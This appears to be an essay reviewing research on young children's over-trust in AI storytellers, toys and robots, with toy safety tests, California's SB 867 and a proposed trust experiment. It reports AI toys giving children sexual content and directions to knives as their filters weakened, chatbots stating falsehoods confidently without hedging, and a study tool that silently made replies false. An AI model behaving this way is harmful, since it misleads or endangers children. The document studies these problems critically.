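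The working helped the girls who read it. At ScienceStars, some noticed a problem and did the sum themselves, and others saw this and did the same. Most of that group marked the answer as wrong. At CompuJam, hardly anyone checked the sum. The answer that Solyst and colleagues print, 1147010, is about a thousand times too small, so a rough estimate would have been enough to show it was wrong.

In these cases, children clearly accepted false statements from a machine. It is less certain that they trusted it too much, because the researchers picked the questions and ChatGPT may have been right about most of what these girls would normally have asked it. The girls also did not judge the same mistakes in a textbook, and they might well have believed wrong instructions for Google Docs from any source, as I suspect many adults would.

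After learning the answers, the girls became much warier. One asked why anybody should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't even multiply. Her caution was reasonable, but a program can be bad at arithmetic and good at something else, so her argument lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Judging newer models by their arithmetic would also mislead her, because they are far better at it and can still be wrong about other things.

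In a study by Ozturk and colleagues, students built chatbots with a tool that had a mode for deliberately giving false answers. A separate model graded each student's instructions, and if it rated them unclear, vague or incoherent, the tool rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but just as fluent and in the same style. Nothing on the screen showed that this was happening. The study focuses on how students designed their chatbots, not on how often they believed the false replies, but it gives some idea of what they took as evidence of accuracy.

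One middle-school student, whose chatbot kept making things up, added a rule telling it always to double-check its information. The student thought this had helped a lot, because the reasoning displayed beside the chatbot's answer now mentioned double-checking. Like the girls who saw ChatGPT's working, this student treated a description of careful work as proof of it. The rule may have helped, but the tool was designed to stop inserting errors once a student's instructions were specific enough. If it helped for that reason, the student learned a rule that works in this tool but may do little for an ordinary chatbot.

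Some younger pupils, aged about 7 to 9, judged a chatbot by the character it played. A teacher recalled one pupil explaining that the class could not trust a chatbot based on their shared story because it had eaten a whole picnic. This is a fair way to judge a character in a story, but it does not help children decide whether the chatbot is right about sharks. A chatbot whose character was kind to everyone would pass the same test, however many facts it got wrong.

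### Age and belief in a machine's mind

Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze (2024) argue in *Honest machines?*, a review in a Frontiers journal, that younger children are more likely to treat a machine as a social being that has intentions and can feel, while older children and adults are more likely to trust it too much as a source of information.

In a 2022 experiment on voice assistants by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, children aged 7 and 8 were more likely than 4- and 5-year-olds to seek facts from an assistant rather than a person, but they preferred to ask a person for personal information. Another experiment, by Noles and others, found that 4-year-olds mainly turned to a person for information, while 5-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine. In a study of adults by Robinette and others, every participant followed an emergency robot after hearing a fire alarm and seeing smoke, even though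 half of them had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Most of this evidence shows a preference for machines, not over-trust. A 7-year-old who asks a voice assistant how far away Mars is, and asks her friend what the friend likes to eat, is sensibly choosing a source that suits each question. The robot in the fire is a case of over-trust, but nobody put children in that situation, so we can't conclude from it that they would have trusted the robot less.

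Other results complicate the pattern. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, adults stayed with an inaccurate partner longer than 6- and 7-year-olds, but the youngest children were also more trusting than slightly older ones. In a study by Vollmer and others, children aged 7 to 9 went along with the judgements of a group of small robots, while adults resisted. Hoehl and colleagues count this result as social trust, since a child may agree with a group to fit in. They also acknowledge that differences between age groups may partly reflect the machines each generation grew up with.

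If the pattern is right, it counts against the idea that children over-trust machines because they think machines have minds. The youngest children, who attribute the most mental abilities to machines, should then over-trust them the most. But a 7-year-old has also learned what computers are good at, which could raise her trust more than her fading belief in their minds lowers it. A fairer test would compare children of the same age who differ in how much mental ability they attribute to the same machine.

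Brink and Wellman (2020) looked for such a link among young children. In The Psychologist's account of the experiment, children saw two robots that differed physically only in colour. One correctly named familiar things, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and the other got every name wrong. The children then chose between the robots' names for unfamiliar objects. According to Hoehl and colleagues' summary, 3-year-olds trusted a robot more when it appeared to have agency, meaning the ability to think or to tell good from bad.

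Flanagan and colleagues did not find this link among 4- to 7-year-olds. Children who thought the robot Nao could think or knew right from wrong trusted it no more than other children did, but those who thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more. Adults who believed the robot could think trusted it less.

Whether children trust a machine may depend at age three on whether they think it has agency, and soon afterwards on whether they think it is knowledgeable, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. If so, a 6-year-old who says that Fluffo gets sad won't necessarily be more likely to believe what it says about whales, but one who says that Fluffo knows a lot probably will be. The link with knowledge is not very surprising, since thinking that a source knows the answers is close to trusting it. Flanagan and colleagues also asked children about Nao's knowledge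 after the game, when those who had gone along with the robot may have had a reason to call it knowledgeable.

The younger children in Li and Yow's study were more lenient toward an inaccurate person than toward an inaccurate robot. If this was because they attributed a mind to the person, they might also be somewhat more lenient toward a machine that seems more like a person. Researchers could test this by having a plain speaker and an animated red panda make the same mistakes in front of 3- and 4-year-olds.

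### Mistakes a child can't see

Most selective-trust tests depend on errors that the child can already recognize, such as a robot calling a ball a shoe. A language model's mistakes are usually harder to catch. A child who asks an AI storyteller whether sharks are fish doesn't know the answer, and a wrong answer is as well-formed as a right one.

*AI just keeps guessing* (2025) reports from earlier research that children's ability to judge AI output depends heavily on their age and prior knowledge, and that they are more likely to over-trust it on unfamiliar subjects. Chatbots also don't mark on the screen which statements are reliable, though such marks would make little difference to a 5-year-old who can't read.

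People often sound unsure when they are, and children can learn from that. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5 per cent of its responses, and never declined to answer. This was one test of a model that newer ones have since replaced, so the error rate can't be applied to today's storytellers. The lack of hedging is more relevant, because it deprives children of a warning they could use. Older voice assistants often said "I don't know" when children asked about unicorns or Santa, and Basu suggests that this made them seem less trustworthy.

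Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted wrong answers less often when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But children may not choose such a chatbot. In Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, students could set how confident their chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. The younger students may have thought that a trustworthy chatbot should sound sure of itself, although the three groups also had different lessons and settings.

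Laboratory informants also make far more mistakes than a good language model, which is right about most of what a young child asks. Many of these informants are wrong every time. Flanagan and colleagues note earlier findings that 4-year-olds will still learn from a person who is occasionally wrong, if that person has also been right. If a storyteller gets one fact in twenty wrong, a child who treats it the same way will probably believe that fact too.

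*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar drawback to trust among people using a chatbot to find information, though the study was not about young children. More trusting users were more accurate when the chatbot was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but a 5-year-old who can't yet read has little of it.

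A child telling a story to a machine can check only whether it gets her story right. She knows that her dragon is called Pip and is afraid of the dark. When the machine gets these details right, much as a robot might correctly call a ball a ball, a child who keeps track of accuracy has a reason to believe its next claim, even one about sharks. It is a weak reason, because the machine can get the details about Pip from the transcript of their conversation, which contains nothing about sharks.

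Responsiveness could then lead a child to over-trust a storyteller even if she applies no social rule to it and doesn't think it has a mind. She would only be judging it by its record, as children do in the experiments with robots. To test this, researchers could have one storyteller get the details of children's stories right and another get them wrong, and then have each make the same false claim about an animal. If children judge by the record, more of them should believe the first storyteller. A child might also distrust the second on subjects where it is right, because it once got a detail of her story wrong.

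## Whether and how safety evaluations should measure over-trust

In the tests that have led shops to withdraw AI toys, an adult talks to the toy and judges whether a child should hear its replies. These tests find serious faults, but they can't show how many of the toy's statements a child would believe, or whether she would believe more of them because the toy seemed to be listening.

### What testers check now

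In 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys for the second year running. Two of the seven chatbot toys it tested, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave testers sexually explicit replies and told them where to find hazardous household items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, so a tester who stopped after one inappropriate question might have passed them.

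Repeating the tests also showed which repairs had worked. In 2025 PIRG found that a teddy bear called Kumma would talk about sex at length, and its maker suspended sales for a time. In 2026 Kumma cut such conversations off, even late in a long chat. Alilo promised a review in 2025, but its bunny failed again in 2026.

Shops responded quickly. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the flagged products. By December, Amazon was making brands get approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

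*How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes a larger test by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They held 180 test conversations with ten chatbots and judged whether each of 1,800 replies challenged, reinforced or intensified a hateful belief. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The researchers did not observe any children.

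Child-safety benchmarks for language models work in a similar way. *MinorBench* (2025) checks whether a model refuses unsafe or unsuitable questions that a child might ask. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) has 200 hostile prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and grades refusals from 0 to 5. Neither age group includes 5-year-olds. A refusal score also won't detect mistakes that a model states politely and confidently, such as a false claim about whales.

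Other tests score how humanlike a model's replies are. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy, in conversations between a model and a simulated user. Most of them first appeared only after several turns. In a follow-up check with 1,101 real users, the behaviours predicted how humanlike people thought the model was. This goes beyond scoring text, but it doesn't measure trust, because a person can find a chatbot very humanlike without believing what it says.

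Campaigners worry about what children come to believe. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay lists "engendering false trust and friendship" among the harms of AI toys. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the overall risk of such toys "Unacceptable" after testing three, and counts attachment among the dangers. But nobody can tell from a toy's replies alone how much false trust it creates.

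### What the law looks at

For four years from 1 January 2027, California will forbid anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The governor approved the law, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes a stand-alone smart speaker that does not keep up a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

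The law sorts products by how social they are, so a speaker with no social features that got every fact about sharks wrong would still be legal. A storytelling app on a parent's phone also seems to fall outside the ban, because an app isn't a physical product.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill applied regardless of the safety measures a manufacturer took. The final text does too, so no test result, whether about a toy's replies or children's trust in it, can exempt a toy before 2031. The bill's sponsor, Children Now (2026), presents the ban's four years as time to modernise the rules. That time could also be used to decide what a safety test should contain.

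In 2025, the California Legislature passed SB 243, which requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and to tell any user they know to be a minor that she is dealing with AI. Telling a child this may correct her idea of what the machine is without making her doubt what it says. The 5-year-olds who learned words from the robot Nao tended to say that robots have only mechanical parts inside, yet they believed Nao over a person who kept making mistakes.

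*Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, covers how people use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 9 per cent of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to, while more than half of the children who used chatbots did so for homework or hobbies. These figures measure what children use chatbots for, not how often they accept a wrong answer. The children were also older than most of those in the storytelling experiments.

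Even if an evaluation found that children trusted a chatbot too much, Ofcom might not be able to act on the result. Its *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers and cannot generate pornography. A storytelling toy that works as intended could easily meet all three conditions.

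### A storyteller assessed by checklist and by children

In her doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, Escobar Planas (2024) assessed an agent that makes up stories with a child, both on paper and with children. She built two versions, one of which was a control. The other followed her guidelines for children's systems and opened with an age check, a request for an adult's consent and a passage meant to make the system transparent to the child.

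She assessed both versions with ALTAI, a questionnaire from an expert group set up by the European Commission. It covers seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness, privacy and transparency. She found the child-friendly version more trustworthy, even though the control had some of the same safeguards.

A checklist like this assesses whether a system deserves trust. Escobar Planas also studied children's perception of the agent, in an experiment on whether they misunderstood its non-human nature and how they shared personal data with it. Transparency had a positive effect, but she concludes that the agent's agency needed a more effective explanation. So a system can do better on the checklist and still leave children unclear about what they are talking to.

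Data sharing is a useful measure because it is a behaviour, but it shows whether a child trusts the storyteller as a confidant, not whether she believes its factual claims.

Another experiment in the thesis is a better model for measuring over-trust. Children worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, with a robot called Haru. Haru was either expressive or neutral, and either reliable or prone to mistakes, which gave four combinations. Children later said whether Haru had seemed sympathetic or serious, and whether it ever made mistakes. This design can show whether an expressive manner makes children overlook errors. Escobar Planas also recorded whether children sought help, but for measuring over-trust it would be more important to record how often they followed help that was wrong.

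### Would it be enough to fix the replies?

The number of false beliefs a child gets from an AI storyteller depends on how many factual claims she hears, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones she believes. Testing the storyteller's replies measures only the share that are wrong. Trust may be worth measuring too, because a machine that seems to listen could increase the other two by keeping her talking and making her more willing to believe it. A 2025 commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School makes a similar point about chatbots in general, attributing the risk partly to their being "designed to make users believe they care".

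If a child accepts 60 per cent of the wrong claims from an attentive storyteller and 45 per cent from a flat one, the attentive one has to make a quarter fewer wrong claims for the child to believe the same number. It is not known whether the difference in real children is close to that large. The closest evidence is Breazeal and colleagues' small experiment, which included no false statements.

A test of replies can also miss behavior that affects which robot children choose to ask. In that experiment, the two robots differed mainly in where they looked, which a transcript wouldn't show, yet most of the children chose to ask the attentive one.

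The PIRG results suggest another reason to measure both. If a toy's filters weaken during a long conversation, its worst statements come when the child has had the most time to get used to it as a partner. Children may not become more accepting as a session goes on, but if they do, a test of the toy alone wouldn't detect it.

There is also a good case for concentrating on the machine's replies. A child can't believe a false claim that the machine never makes, and halving the errors halves the false beliefs at any given level of trust. A laboratory can run thousands of prompts on the day a new model comes out, whereas a study with children takes months, and the product may be running on a different model by the time it is finished. Evaluators also don't need to know how many 3-year-olds would believe the Alilo bunny about where to find bleach to conclude that it shouldn't tell them.

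This works less well for ordinary mistakes, which developers can reduce but not eliminate. Some happen because the toy mishears what is said. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a BBC investigation in which a teddy, asked how babies are made, apparently misheard and replied, "I can't help with killing you". It is also unclear how to correct what a character says about itself. A fact-checker would not flag "I missed you" as an error in a story, but a child may take it literally.

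A tester can have one language model play a 5-year-old and talk to another, which is an inexpensive way to draw out bad replies over long conversations. But when the simulated child says that she believes sharks are mammals, her answer reflects the model's prediction of what a child would say. The model may already contain correct information about sharks, and it hasn't had the experience of spending ten minutes with a red panda character that looks at it. Researchers would have to compare its answers with those of real children before relying on them, and there are hardly any results on trust to use for that comparison.

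Tests for older toy hazards suggest a compromise. According to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the biggest dangers used to be choking and lead. Laboratories test for choking hazards without children, by checking whether a part fits into a cylinder roughly the size of a toddler's throat. They can do this because they already know the relevant facts about throats.

Evaluators could test for over-trust the same way. Researchers would measure how much a few common features, such as a face that follows the child or a memory of yesterday's story, change what real children accept. Testers could then check new products for the features that mattered. This would need far fewer children than a trust test for every toy. However, features may have different effects in combination, so researchers would have to repeat some of the work as designs changed.

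Researchers can measure how AI affects adults. *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, described in Children of the Digital Age, reports two experiments with control groups and a total of 14,779 adults. They tested whether conversations with AI, averaging about seven minutes, changed what people did, such as signing real petitions. A test for young children would have to be smaller and gentler.

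### A test with true and false claims

A test for over-trust could compare two versions of an animated character that make the same claims, word for word, in the same voice.

1. The child makes up a story with the character. The attentive version looks at her, nods when she pauses and brings her ideas into its replies. The flat version looks straight ahead and gives replies that would fit any story.
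2. During the session, the character makes several factual claims about things that children of her age rarely know. Half are true and half are false.
3. Afterwards, an adult who doesn't know which version she met asks about each subject. The child chooses among pictures or says "I don't know".

A child counts as accepting a claim if she gives the character's answer as her own. Subtracting the share of false claims she accepts from the share of true claims she accepts shows how well she tells true from false. A child who accepts every claim scores 0, as does a child who accepts none.

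Suppose that children hear 200 true and 200 false claims from each version, with these invented results:

| Measure | Attentive version | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 180 of 200 (0.90) | 150 of 200 (0.75) |
| False claims accepted | 120 of 200 (0.60) | 90 of 200 (0.45) |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All claims accepted | 300 of 400 (0.75) | 240 of 400 (0.60) |

The difference is 0.30 for both, so by this measure the children are equally good at telling true from false. But the attentive version leads to 30 more false beliefs and 30 more true ones, so the children have become more accepting of everything.

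The last row shows the over-trust more directly. Each version is right half the time, but children accept 75 per cent of what the attentive version tells them and 60 per cent of what the flat one does. Their acceptance rate is therefore 25 percentage points above the attentive version's accuracy and 10 points above the flat version's.

Psychologists often use another measure of how well people tell true from false, called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve before subtracting. On this measure the attentive version does better, scoring 1.03 against 0.80 for the flat one. A manufacturer who published only d′ could present the attentive character as an improvement, so an evaluation should always report both acceptance rates.

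No product on sale should be wrong half the time, and the trade-off changes when errors are rare. If a storyteller makes 1,000 claims and 20 are wrong, the same acceptance rates mean that children would believe 882 true claims and 12 false ones from the attentive version, compared with 735 true and 9 false from the flat one. The attentive version therefore adds 147 true beliefs and 3 false ones. Most parents would probably accept this if the claims were about sharks, but not if one of the three extra false beliefs was that the berries in the garden are safe to eat. Evaluators therefore have to report what the errors are about as well as how many children believed them.

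The test could also underestimate how much children would accept from a more accurate character at home, because children who keep track of accuracy may grow suspicious of one that is wrong half the time. Using fewer false claims would help, but would require more children.

The test would need many children, because a 5-year-old won't sit through 400 claims. If each child heard ten true and ten false claims, 20 children could cover the 400 for each version. But some children are more trusting than others, so one child's answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between answers from the same child is 0.3, the 200 answers about false claims carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The gap between 0.60 and 0.45 could then easily be chance.

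Some children will also pick the character's answer by guessing, or because they already believed it. A third group that hears no claims would show how often this happens. Memory could also affect the results, since a child who was more absorbed by the attentive version may remember more of what it told her. To separate memory from trust, the adult could ask what the character said about sharks and then what the child herself thinks. A child who remembers the claim and rejects it is responding as a well-calibrated child should.

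### Telling children things that aren't true

One of Children Now's arguments for California's ban was that children should not be "experimental subjects" for testing the safety of new products. The group was objecting to toys already on the market, but researchers who plan an experiment that misleads children must answer the same objection.

Most selective-trust tests avoid much of the difficulty by using errors that children can recognise. A test of over-trust can't do this, because it has to measure whether children accept errors they can't recognise. Using invented animals doesn't solve the problem, because there are no facts about them to get wrong.

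An evaluation could test over-trust with false claims about something trivial that the child can soon check. For example, the storyteller could say that a closed box contains a shell when it really contains a button. An adult asks the child what she thinks is inside and then lets her open it, so any false belief lasts only about a minute. But a child may trust a machine less about the contents of a box in the same room, which it has no obvious way of seeing, than about a subject such as sharks.

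If researchers test children with false claims about the world, they should get the parents' consent and the child's agreement, correct every false claim before the child leaves, and check a week later that she remembers the correction rather than the claim. They should leave out food, medicine, fire and strangers, so the test can't directly measure whether children accept the most dangerous advice. Researchers could use harmless instructions instead, such as putting a sock on the table, though children may follow a silly instruction as a joke.

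Researchers could also wait for real errors instead of planting them. Families could use a storyteller at home, and researchers could search the transcripts for mistakes and ask the child about them. This would avoid deliberately misleading the child. But if a storyteller makes two factual claims per session and one claim in fifty is wrong, there would be one error every 25 sessions on average, and researchers would have to read many private conversations to find it. They would also have to correct each mistake they found.

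Leaving over-trust untested doesn't protect children from false statements either. The coalition of child-safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three. It wanted sales suspended until independent tests show the toys are safe. A small experiment in which researchers correct the false claims is easier to defend than an unmonitored toy whose false claims go uncorrected, as long as the researchers expect to learn something they couldn't find out from the replies.

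In California, evaluators may have to run the test with a character on a screen, because SB 867 bans making toys with AI chatbots as well as selling them, and its text has no exception for research.

### Choosing a remedy

An evaluation that finds over-trust should also help a designer decide what to do about it. Switching from the attentive version to the flat one in the example would prevent 30 false beliefs, but it would also prevent 30 true ones. A better remedy would lower acceptance of false claims to 0.45 while leaving acceptance of true ones at 0.90, which would raise the difference to 0.45. Which remedy is likely to achieve this depends on why children believe the machine.

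If the media equation is right, a voice and a face make children defer to a machine regardless of what they think it is, so the designer should remove some of these social cues. Telling the child that Fluffo is a computer would do little, because Reeves and Nass found that adults who knew they were using a computer were still polite to it. British guidance on products for schools also warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood", according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality*. But removing cues might not make children believe the machine less, since adults in Georgia Tech's experiments liked a humanlike agent better but followed a robotic one more. The designer would have to test the plainer version before assuming it was safer.

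If children are responding to real responsiveness, making the storyteller ignore them would take away something they correctly value, and perhaps some of what they learn from it. Honest signals of its limits would be a better remedy. The storyteller could say when it didn't catch a word or doesn't know an answer, and use a distinct sound to mark where the story stops and a fact begins. It could also stop calling every idea wonderful. A warning before a doubtful claim helps only if the system can identify its doubtful claims. If it says "I'm not sure" before true and false claims alike, children will accept both less often but will be no better at telling them apart.

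The obvious remedy for a child who sincerely believes that the machine has a mind is to teach her that it doesn't. The University of Amsterdam experiments give some reason to expect that this would lower her trust, though they didn't test whether it made children better at rejecting false statements. The lesson would have to cover mistakes as well as feelings, because a child can learn that Fluffo is never sad and still think that it knows everything. A child who is only pretending already knows that the panda isn't real, but she needs to be able to tell when it switches from story to fact. The sound that marks a fact might be enough for that.

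A parent in the room could help under any of these explanations, by questioning a claim or suggesting that they look it up. The children who met Fluffo exchanged turns with their parent far more often than with the chatbot, so a parent would have plenty of chances to correct it. But parents can't correct a claim they don't know is false, and few could say offhand where tarsiers live. If some children took the test with a parent present, researchers should record which false claims the parent challenged and which they let pass, since a child may take a parent's nod as confirmation.
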